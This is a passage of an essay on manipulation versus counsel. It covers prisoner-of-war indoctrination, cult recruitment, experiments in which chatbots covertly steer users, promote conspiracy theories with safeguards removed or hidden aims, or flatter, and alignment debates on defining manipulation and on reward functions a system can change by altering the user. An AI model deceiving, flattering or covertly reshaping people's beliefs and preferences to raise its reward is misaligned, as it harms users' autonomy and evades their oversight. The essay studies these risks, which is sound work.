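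These figures don't measure belief directly. The committee worked for the Secretary of Defense and wanted to reassure the public. It counted only serious offences. Schein said that few men avoided collaboration altogether, and that most at some point did things that seemed trivial to them but were useful to the Chinese.

But prisoners could collaborate without changing their minds. The psychologist Albert Biderman argued that prisoners confessed to crimes such as germ warfare because they wanted the torture to stop, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Albert Biderman*. Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who also interviewed returning prisoners, found that their thinking soon went back to normal. The captors controlled these men's food, sleep and company, and could make many of them say what the captors wanted, but seem to have changed very few of them permanently.

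Schein found it harder to judge the effects on China's own population, who, unlike the prisoners, had no other society to return to. He saw massive outward conformity, and thought the message appealed strongly to serious young people who wanted to make the country powerful.

### Joining the Moonies

By the 1970s, opponents of new religious movements were using the idea of brainwashing to explain why young people joined. One of the best-known cases was the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies. The church did not lock its recruits in a camp, so its case is a better test of whether persuasion alone can close off a person's other values.

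The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church for nearly seven years. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists her British samples as 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) compares the church's methods to a salesman's. Hosts never left guests alone and complimented them constantly; someone in Liverpool told Barker she had a beautiful nose.

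Barker followed up about 1,000 people who went to an introductory workshop in 1979. Roughly 10% joined for more than a week, and about 4% were full-time members two years later, so most who joined had left by then.

Barker rejected the brainwashing theory, partly because it doesn't explain why so many guests never joined and so many members left. A critic can reply that a method may fail with most people and still explain what happened to the rest. Opponents of the church have also argued that 4% is remarkably high. They point out that only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's crusades came forward at his call, and that those who did then went back to their jobs and families, while the Moonies became full-time missionaries.

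The comparison is loose, because people who give up a weekend for a workshop are probably already more interested than a stadium crowd. Still, a full-time commitment is a large change, and 4% is too many to dismiss. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of these people would have joined some other demanding movement anyway.

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied the Unification Church's 21-day sequence of workshops in *Psychological induction into the large-group*. After the first two days, 71% of the guests left. Another 20% stayed longer but didn't join, and 9% joined. The guests who stayed longer without joining accepted the church's beliefs as much as the joiners did and felt just as close to the group, but the joiners had weaker ties to people outside the group.

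This doesn't prove that outside ties kept people from joining, because people with weak ties may differ in other ways. But it fits what happened to the prisoners from Korea, who mostly went back to their old opinions when they returned to their old lives. Coercive persuasion seems to depend heavily on continuing to control whom a person spends time with. If so, it narrows people's values mainly while they remain in the group, and being able to leave matters a great deal. Leaving is much harder for someone like Mara, who depends on her group for her job and her flat, than for a guest whose friends are expecting her back on Monday.

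Unlike value capture, coercive persuasion needs people who are trying to persuade, though they may sincerely believe that they are saving someone. It is also easier to notice, at least at the start. A prisoner knows who his captors are, and a guest who is flattered repeatedly can usually guess that somebody wants something from her.

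## What experiments show about influence by AI systems

Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church had no comparison group. Researchers who study chatbots can create one by randomly assigning some people to talk with a program instructed to change their minds and others to have an ordinary conversation. They then compare the two groups.

The chatbots in these experiments are large language models, AI systems that have learned from vast amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. Most of the experiments measure opinions about policies or facts. A person can change her opinion of a tax without changing her values or being manipulated, so interpreting each result requires looking at how the chatbot influenced people and exactly what changed.

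### Arguing with champions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied political persuasion in three experiments with more than 76,000 participants, 19 models and over 700 issues. Long conversations full of information moved opinions most.

Some of the same researchers then compared chatbots with skilled humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), using nearly 19,000 conversations from 6,923 people. In most of their experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a chatbot or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

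The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points further. The chatbots also outperformed 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

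The chatbots seem to have won mainly by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising with the chatbot that beat them. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and chatbots, those that made more claims persuaded more. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did. This explanation is likely but not certain, because slowing a chatbot down changes more than the number of claims it makes.

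In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with a chatbot raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

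Chatbots can also change how people feel about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues describe experiments during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the shifts in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points. The chatbots relied mostly on factual claims and evidence, some of which were inaccurate.

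These experiments measured persuasion, but it is less clear that the persuasion was rational. Few people can examine 37 claims in 15 minutes. In the debating experiments, people's sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Klenk treats manipulation as careless influence. On this account, someone who piles up claims because they persuade, whether or not they are true, is manipulating even if the conclusion is right.

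The experiments don't show that anybody's values changed. A voter who comes round to a policy may only have learned what it would cost.

### True claims and false ones

False claims can persuade about as well as true ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. One participant chose the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

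The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when this version argued for a theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar changes and rarely refused to promote a theory.

The researchers then told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11 points, but arguing for one now raised it by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the chatbot didn't do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest, it could still mislead people by paltering, which means stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, as Irving did when he told Tonya that his cousin had come home within a year.

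In a fourth experiment, the researchers told newer models to promote a theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a model that resists this use, but the developers of the other three models had not done so.

The conversations that promoted conspiracy theories come close to manipulation. The chatbots were allowed to lie, except in the experiment on accuracy, and deliberately giving someone false beliefs is manipulation on accounts based on trickery. The conversations that argued against the theories look more like rational persuasion. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs by about the same amount, so the size of a change in someone's opinion doesn't show whether manipulation caused it.

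Right after the conversations, Costello and colleagues told the misled participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to below where it had started. These people could evidently still revise a belief they had held for a few minutes. It might be much harder to correct someone who has believed a theory for a year and made friends through it, as Leo did through his youth group.

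### Hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied chatbots that concealed their aims, unlike a chatbot that openly argues for a conspiracy theory. Their 233 participants considered imaginary situations involving either purchases or emotional troubles, and rated four options in each. One option was good and three were harmful, such as buying far more than they needed or blaming themselves for a conflict. The participants then discussed the situation with a chatbot and rated the options again. Some had a chatbot that tried to help them, and others had one with secret instructions to promote a harmful option.

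In the emotional situations, participants switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases after talking with a chatbot that had a hidden aim, compared with 13% after talking with a helpful one. For purchases, the rates were about 61% with a hidden aim and 30% without. (The abstract and the results section give slightly different numbers.) Some of the chatbots with hidden aims also had a set of psychological tactics, including guilt trips and false urgency, but these made almost no difference to how often people switched to a harmful option.

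Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring manipulation directly. The chatbots concealed their purpose and worked against the participants' interests, yet most participants found them helpful. In the purchase decisions, 13% of those who talked with the simpler manipulative chatbot and 29% of those who talked with the one that used tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

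But the choices were imaginary, so a bad one had no consequences. The study also had no group that decided without a chatbot. Because the helpful chatbot steered people towards the good option, the gap between the groups combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Like the car dealer's customer, a participant who chose the worse product probably cared about the same things as before.

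### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, participants came to discuss the topic on which the chatbot was meant to change their views. Most people who open a chatbot want help with everyday tasks, such as writing an email or finding a recipe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion during such everyday use. They built a chatbot much like commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. During the main part of the study, they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week on subjects of their choice.

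After four weeks, the researchers changed the chatbot's instructions for some users. For the next eight weeks, whenever a conversation touched on a related topic such as jobs or taxes, the chatbot could slip in a sentence or two against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other users kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

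The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions differ), while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by 0.034, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The open conversation shifted support for a government payment of $1,500 a month to every adult by about 21 percentage points, and the covert persuasion shifted it by about 1.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in the covert group never saw a mention. This was after the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to the app to create more openings.

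The rarity of the intended argument can't fully explain the small effect, though. The covert instruction raised the share of users who encountered the argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If those users had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that.

The covert persuasion was also brief. When basic income came up in a conversation, the chatbot's sentences about it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Forgetting may also have reduced the effect. Among people who had a suitable conversation in the day before the final survey, the covert persuasion had an effect of about 0.10 standard deviations, though these people may differ from other users in other ways.

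Users in the covert group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased, and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them, than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade more people but would probably also lose more customers.

If manipulation is hidden influence, this is a clear case of attempted manipulation, but it had a far smaller effect than open argument. Secrecy may have been part of the reason, because a chatbot that must avoid suspicion can't spend fifteen minutes arguing against basic income.

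### Why laboratory effects shrink

Researchers have found for decades that persuasion looks stronger in experiments than outside them. Publication bias accounts for much of the gap between the effects found in published nudge trials and in government ones. It can't explain the gap in the chatbot study, because the same researchers measured both effects in the same pool of people.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid conversations overstate the danger to democracy. They cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In one week of September 2026, during the midterm campaign, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

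Hackenburg and colleagues partly agree. They accept that long political conversations are hard to reproduce outside paid studies, and that a message's reach often matters more than its persuasiveness. But the laboratory figures may still be right for people who do have such conversations. The two results concern different questions, and the disagreement is mainly about how often people will talk to chatbots about politics in future.

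The field experiment also tested only one mild form of covert influence. Velez and colleagues changed a chatbot's instructions, while a company could retrain the model. A company could also slant the model's answers on many subjects at once, though outsiders who compared the answers over time would have more chances to notice. The participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them warier. But persuasion should have been easier than usual in other ways, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid people to keep talking. A similar attempt to change views on abortion might achieve even less.

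The researchers had planned to survey people again four weeks later, but they dropped the follow-up when the first effect was so small, so we don't know whether the effect of 0.034 lasted.

The biggest question the experiment leaves open is how advice affects people who ask for it. When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her partner, it can influence her in every reply without changing the subject.

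### Asking for a verdict

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. A model rated the conversations to protect users' privacy, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ratings of a separate set of conversations.

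They were interested in whether a chatbot might distort people's beliefs, their value judgements or their actions. In their terms, a value judgement is distorted if it isn't authentic to the person's own values. A single conversation seldom reveals what those values are, so the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for distortion. For value judgements, the scale had four levels:

- **None:** the chatbot helps the user work out their own values and offers several perspectives.
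- **Mild:** the user occasionally asks for its opinion about values but keeps the final say.
- **Moderate:** the user regularly treats it as a judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Severe:** the user hands over moral judgement systematically, for example by trusting only the chatbot's ethical guidance.

The instructions to the rating model are meant to separate distortion from moral learning. They exclude educational settings, exploration in which users make sense of the ideas for themselves, and conversations in which the chatbot only agrees with a judgement the user has already made. In one example, a chatbot that recommends a job because the user has said they value stability is applying the user's own standard. If it recommends the job because the pay is better, it is introducing its own standard, unless the user has already said that pay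 comes first.

The test depends on who supplies the standard, so it is hard to apply to people who want a new one. A chatbot that helped Daniel learn to love jazz would have to introduce a value he didn't hold. The exception for exploration would probably cover this case, but the rater would have to judge from one transcript whether he was learning to listen to jazz himself or just adopting the chatbot's taste.

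Severe potential for distorted value judgements appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. Users nearly always asked for the moral verdict themselves, such as whether they had been wrong or what they should do about a partner, and they seldom argued with the answer.

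The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, a user had done something that didn't seem to express their own values, such as sending a message the chatbot wrote and immediately regretting it. The researchers found no distorted value judgements.

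That last result is weak evidence that such cases are rare, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They could detect a distorted judgement only if the user complained about it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had shifted might see nothing to complain about, just as Tonya thanked Irving for teaching her to put family first.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, value judgements or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where users showed signs of having made distorted value judgements or acted against their values, probably because those signs often included regret. But it was above average where users had come to believe something false. Users' approval is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot has misled them,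 at least until they find out.

The study measured how often people give a chatbot the opportunity to decide a moral question for them, not whether the chatbot persuaded them or changed their values. A user who asks whether she was wrong to shout at her sister may disagree with the answer and act on her own view.

### Flattery

Chatbots can flatter people, as the hosts at the Unification Church's workshops did. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, people who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot became less willing to make up with the other person.

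*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a longer trial with 1,400 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The main finding was that people who had used the flattering chatbot found dealing with other people harder and less enjoyable. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, reports a related pattern from long-running British trials, in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

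Flattery could affect a person's future values without promoting any particular value. Friends and relatives often raise the objections that make someone think again. If talking to them comes to feel like a chore, a person may hear fewer objections and find it harder to revise her values. This is a conjecture. The trial measured how people felt about human company, not what they valued, and three weeks is a short time for values to change.

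### Moral judgements two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. For four of the cases, each participant then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and for four others, with a chatbot that talked about something else.

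The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. The high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation, and to 6.8 two weeks later. The low ratings, which only 26 participants had given, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other cases hardly changed.

These figures are hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Someone who gives an unusually high rating will tend to give a lower one the next time, with or without a chatbot. This might not show up in the comparison cases, because their average rating was about 5.4, so high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this explanation out. A simpler safeguard would have been to have the chatbot push some ratings away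 from the middle.

Even if the whole effect is real, a change in how participants rated one act doesn't show that their values changed. A participant might become more lenient towards the manager because the chatbot suggested that the relative needed the money, and still care about fairness as much as before. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts didn't change consistently, although one might expect them to if their underlying values had changed.

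The researchers also infer that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a conclusion and still like it just as much. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

### What the studies leave unmeasured

None of these studies measured the range of values a person could come to hold. The table compares what they measured and how long they followed people.

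| Study | What it measured | Kind of influence | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions on policies, and donations | Open argument, with some false claims | 5 to 10 months later for opinions |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Honest or deceptive argument | Same session |
| Sabour and colleagues | Choices in imaginary situations | Advice with a hidden aim | Same session |
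| Velez and colleagues | Opinion on basic income | Covert remarks, or one open argument | End of the eight weeks |
| Sharma and colleagues | Opportunities for distortion | Mostly verdicts and advice that users asked for | Same conversation |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Feelings about human company | Flattery | End of the three weeks |
| Teng and colleagues | Ratings of immoral acts | Argument with an undisclosed aim | Two weeks later |

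Two of the results bear on whether people can later revise at least the opinions that a chatbot has influenced. People gave up a new belief in a conspiracy theory when a second chatbot corrected it, and most of the effect of a persuasive conversation about policy faded within months. Neither result suggests that a single conversation does much to stop people from changing their minds later. But the prisoners from Korea also mostly recovered, and they did so at home, away from their captors. Someone who talks with the same chatbot every day for years has no such break from its influence, and no experiment has lasted nearly that long.

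Longer studies would still miss the range of a person's future values if they collected only ratings. After a year of conversations with a chatbot, two people might both rate the importance of family 9 out of 10, but only one might still be able to take a good argument for moving abroad seriously. To detect this difference, researchers would have to present both people with such an argument and see how they responded. They would also need a comparison group who had spent the year without the chatbot, because people's values settle with age anyway.

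## Whether the distinction can be defined for a machine

People get by with a rough idea of manipulation, but a developer building an AI system that doesn't manipulate anyone needs a more exact definition. Training pushes a system towards whatever the developer measures, and a capable system may find ways to score well on a rough measure while still manipulating people. Some researchers doubt that a more exact definition exists.

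### Byrnes's argument

The most thorough statement of this doubt comes from Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Byrnes studies how to make future AI safe if it learns and plans roughly as human brains do. In one of his examples, Bob lies to you about what a button does, and you press it. Most people would say that this happened because of what Bob wanted, not because of what you wanted. Byrnes thinks we reach this verdict by tracing the act back to somebody's free will, which we picture as a starting point with no causes of its own. His argument has five steps:

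1. People call an act the result of manipulation when they trace it back to someone else's will instead of the person's own.
2. They think of a will as having no earlier causes.
3. In fact every desire has earlier causes, such as hormones, upbringing and what other people say.
4. A very capable AI will model people accurately, so its concepts will leave out the uncaused will.
5. An aversion to manipulating people won't constrain the AI's plans if it depends on a concept that the AI no longer uses in planning.

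Byrnes compares this with the way the moon seems to follow you as you walk. A NASA engineer sees the same illusion but doesn't use it to calculate an orbit. An AI might likewise keep something like our intuition about manipulation but not use it when planning.

He also thinks we call an influence "counsel" when we like it and "manipulation" when we don't. People who become good at changing what others want usually see themselves as inspiring leaders. An AI with a strong aim of its own might similarly shift people's opinions towards that aim while classing each step as helpful advice.

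The first two steps are the weakest. Noggle defines manipulation by the mistakes it causes, and Klenk by a lack of concern for whether a method reveals reasons. Neither definition refers to an uncaused will. A commenter on Byrnes's post made the same point about deception, in which every step has an ordinary cause. One agent tells another something false, and the second predictably forms a false belief and acts on it in a way that serves the first.

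Byrnes replied that he discussed free will partly to show that a definition of manipulation might not exist. We can be sure that socks exist without being able to define a sock, but he thinks we shouldn't be so sure that manipulation does. His case therefore depends mostly on whether any proposed definition works.

Max Harms, who researches AI that defers to human control, thinks Byrnes discards too much. A thermostat compares room temperature with a set point and acts to reduce the difference. Harms argues that we can define a basic kind of wanting by such control relations, though human wanting is more complicated. The relations hold whatever caused them, and we can still ask who chose the set point. Byrnes accepts that this definition may capture much of what we mean by wanting, but says the ordinary idea also contains the confused part.

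Harms's reply shows that an AI could model people accurately and still represent what they want, but it doesn't specify which ways of changing those wants are acceptable. If someone brainwashed Tonya into wanting nothing but paperclips, she would pursue paperclips as genuinely as she once pursued a career.

John Wentworth gave a more indirect reason to expect a definition. He argued that a general intelligence presumably solves big problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the part working on one small problem could take over the other parts, the system would never finish anything complicated. So, he concluded, any powerful AI must already have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other. Byrnes answered that people manage this by keeping the larger goal at the back of their minds. Even if Wentworth is right, a rule that keeps the parts of one mind working together might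 not work between Tonya and an AI, because the parts serve a shared goal and Tonya may still be working out hers.

Seth Herd agrees with Byrnes that no sharp line separates manipulation from help, because people's long-term wants aren't settled. But he thinks human judgement can tell the two apart well enough to give us a future we would like very much. Whether that judgement is good enough depends partly on how hard the AI tries to get round it.

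### Comparing a person with other versions of herself

In 2024 Harms suggested penalising an AI for any difference between a person's values after it acts and the values they would have had if it had done nothing. If Tonya asked an AI adviser about the job abroad, the adviser would be penalised for any change its answer made to her values. Harms called this a stopgap because it would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy.

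Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what someone wants. Harms replied that he meant basic values, not the plans that serve them. Harms would accept the AI telling him that a shop is closed, even though he would then no longer want to go there, but he wouldn't want it to change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his objection, though he still doesn't know how to build such an abstract distinction into the AI he has in mind.

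Under Harms's rule, the adviser could tell Tonya about rents, but it couldn't help Daniel learn to love jazz. The rule also treats what would have happened without the AI as the standard. If Irving would otherwise spend a year teaching Tonya to put family first, the adviser has to leave her with the values Irving would have given her.

Another proposal uses ideal reflection as the standard. The AI gives counsel if it moves Tonya towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions, and manipulates her if it moves her away. This would allow teaching, but her reflection might end in different places depending on what she read first, and Byrnes wonders whether a person with unlimited time to reflect would even stay sane. The test also leaves out the AI's method, so an AI that used guilt to push Tonya towards her ideal conclusion would count as giving counsel.

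The Alignment Research Center has sketched a way to handle several possible end points for a person's values. As a commenter on Byrnes's post understands it, the AI would imagine the futures its possible actions lead to, and take an action only if the person's future selves across all those futures approve of it on the whole. Suppose an advert could persuade anyone to fill the world with paperclips. The selves who saw it would approve, but most would not have seen it. Those who hadn't could ask an honest AI what the advert led to, and would reject it.

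The commenter also gives the example of an AI that can show you a series of experiences, each of which makes you care more about either cats or dogs. The first moves you by 1/2 unit, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on. By choosing only cat experiences, the AI could move you almost one unit toward cats. But if every sequence counts equally, your future selves are spread evenly from one unit on the dog side of your present view to one unit on the cat side. Their average is your present view, so the AI gains no freedom to push you either way.

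Suppose there is only one such experience, which moves you one unit towards cats. If futures with and without it count equally, the average moves half a unit. If the experience is so strange that few of the AI's possible actions would produce it, the average moves less than that. The method limits the AI's influence by giving more influence to whoever decides how much each future counts.

### Power, conclusions and impact

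An AI could instead try to increase people's power to get what they want. Jacob Cannell, who has defended this aim, admits in reply to Byrnes that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term power. He compares this to the choices parents face with their children. An AI with this aim might frighten a student into finishing her degree. By the same measure, the woman who wants only paperclips might be doing well if she owned a factory that could make them.

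A narrower aim is for people to keep their power over the AI. A podcast summary by Wilbin describes Harms's plan to train AI to defer to human control as its only objective, with no separate moral values. Potham (2025) describes a similar design, in which the AI best meets its own objective by helping a person understand, guide, modify and control it. Such an AI should let Tonya switch it off. But Potham also requires it to accept changes without manipulating anyone, so the design relies on the concept of manipulation that others hoped to define through power. The AI might also gradually change what Tonya uses her control for, even if she keeps full control of it.

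We could also forbid the AI from aiming at any particular conclusion. It would give Tonya information but have no preference about what she ends up wanting. This would rule out the experimental chatbots that argued for a candidate or a conspiracy theory. Byrnes likes a lot about the idea but rejects it, because he wants AI to explain new and difficult facts, especially about the dangers of AI. A good teacher notices when a pupil is confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation. An AI that didn't care what people ended up believing would have no reason to do this.

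A commenter suggested a compromise in which the AI tries to get people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, but doesn't try to get them to accept the conclusion. This seems the most promising of these proposals. A teacher can check whether a pupil can explain an argument and still let the pupil reject it. But the teacher also has to choose which arguments to explain, and in what order. Indifference to the conclusion doesn't guarantee kindness either. An AI that aimed only for understanding might give Jacques the best arguments for atheism as clearly as his cousin James did, and Jacques might still kill himself.

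Another proposal is to limit the AI's impact, on the grounds that changing someone's goals usually has large effects. Byrnes replies that good advice has large effects too. If Tonya's prospective employer really is about to go bankrupt, telling her so may change the next ten years of her life. A chatbot that flatters her into buying a slightly better phone has much less impact but is more manipulative.

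### Leaving the judgement to people

If none of these definitions works, an AI could learn from many examples which interactions people consider manipulative. Byrnes regards this as giving up on a definition, and worries that the AI could gradually change the judgements it learns from. If people came to see constant flattery as ordinary politeness, an AI that followed their new judgements would be allowed to flatter them.

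Herd would give users a more active part by having them tell the AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation and to report doubtful cases. In his example, an AI that has acquired a minor liking for pink ponies might admit that it keeps describing futures in ways that make ponies look wonderful, and the user could tell it to stop.

Another commenter replied that the AI might arrange things so that you never ask, or so that someone more easily pleased asks instead. It might also persuade you in ways you wouldn't recognise as manipulation at the time, though you would object if someone described them to you today. Herd answers that an AI whose main aim is to follow your instructions wouldn't look for ways round them. This answer assumes that your objections guide what the AI is trying to do, whereas the commenter imagines an AI with some other aim that your objections obstruct. Herd's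 proposal therefore depends on training an AI to have the right main aim, which is an unsolved problem.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The proposals so far are attempts to find a single test for manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four elements of manipulation that researchers might measure separately.

A system has an *incentive* to change people in some way if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. One can look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path runs from the system's actions through the user's state of mind to its reward. A video recommender rewarded for total viewing time over several months has such a path, because it can change people so that they watch more. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and it may also manipulate without one,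 for example by copying tactics from novels in its training data.

*Intent* is meant to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. Under this paper's definition, a system intends something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One possible test is to change how its actions affect people and see whether it adapts. If an app's users stopped responding to guilt and its algorithm switched to flattery, the algorithm would seem to be pursuing influence over them. However, researchers don't agree on how much adaptation is enough to show intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to an AI based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions or foreseeable effects. That avoids looking inside the machine, but relying on foreseeable effects is closer to a test of negligence than of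 intent.

*Covertness* is how far people are unaware of the system's attempt to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, but guilt trips are a problem for this view and for philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence. For this reason, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a useful but fallible sign of manipulation. Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking people whether an AI influenced them may encourage them to say yes. Few people know how a recommender works, so if this ignorance counts, almost every recommender is covert.

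*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) nevertheless defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and measures its effect by how far the user's beliefs shift. This is reasonable in an experiment where the researchers gave the chatbot its hidden objective, but in an ordinary conversation a shift in belief wouldn't be enough to show manipulation.

*Harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a user would have become more politically extreme without a recommender, and the recommender keeps her moderate. Whether it has harmed her depends on a political judgement. The comparison is also ambiguous, because "without a recommender" could mean random videos, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all.

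Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, which avoids having to judge whether the influence is harmful. Carroll and colleagues object, giving the example of a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without acting on it. Students can also agree to this influence, as someone might ask a recommender to get them interested in maths.

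### When the AI can change the scores

A later paper considers an AI that serves someone whose preferences it can change. AI researchers often model a task as a series of steps. At each step the AI acts, the situation changes, and a reward function scores the result. The AI learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score.

The reward function usually stays fixed. In the model from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), it depends on the person's state of mind, written θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change θ. Different versions of the person can therefore score the same action differently, and the designer has to decide which scores count.

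In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Each time it does, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and each time it doesn't, he is his ordinary self. With one step per day, his two selves score the AI's actions like this:

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the scores that Bob gives each day. If it does nothing for three days, the total is 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. If it shows him conspiracy theories every day, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over H days, showing them scores −100 + 100(H − 1) and doing nothing scores 10H, so showing them gives the higher total over three or more days. The AI therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he hates the idea at the start. Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks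 over time work in a similar way, because they count each click when it happens.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that the designer could choose:

| Whose scores count | What the AI does to ordinary Bob | General weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day | Converts him, given at least three days | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even in one day | Ignores everyone he was before |
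| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Can stop him from changing his mind later |
| Those of the person he would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him become better than that |
| Bob's on each day, if the AI doesn't alter how he develops | Leaves him alone | May allow the AI to do very little |
| Bob's today, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | Ignores later costs |
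| One version of Bob, chosen in advance | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose |
| Every possible Bob's, with none worse off than if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

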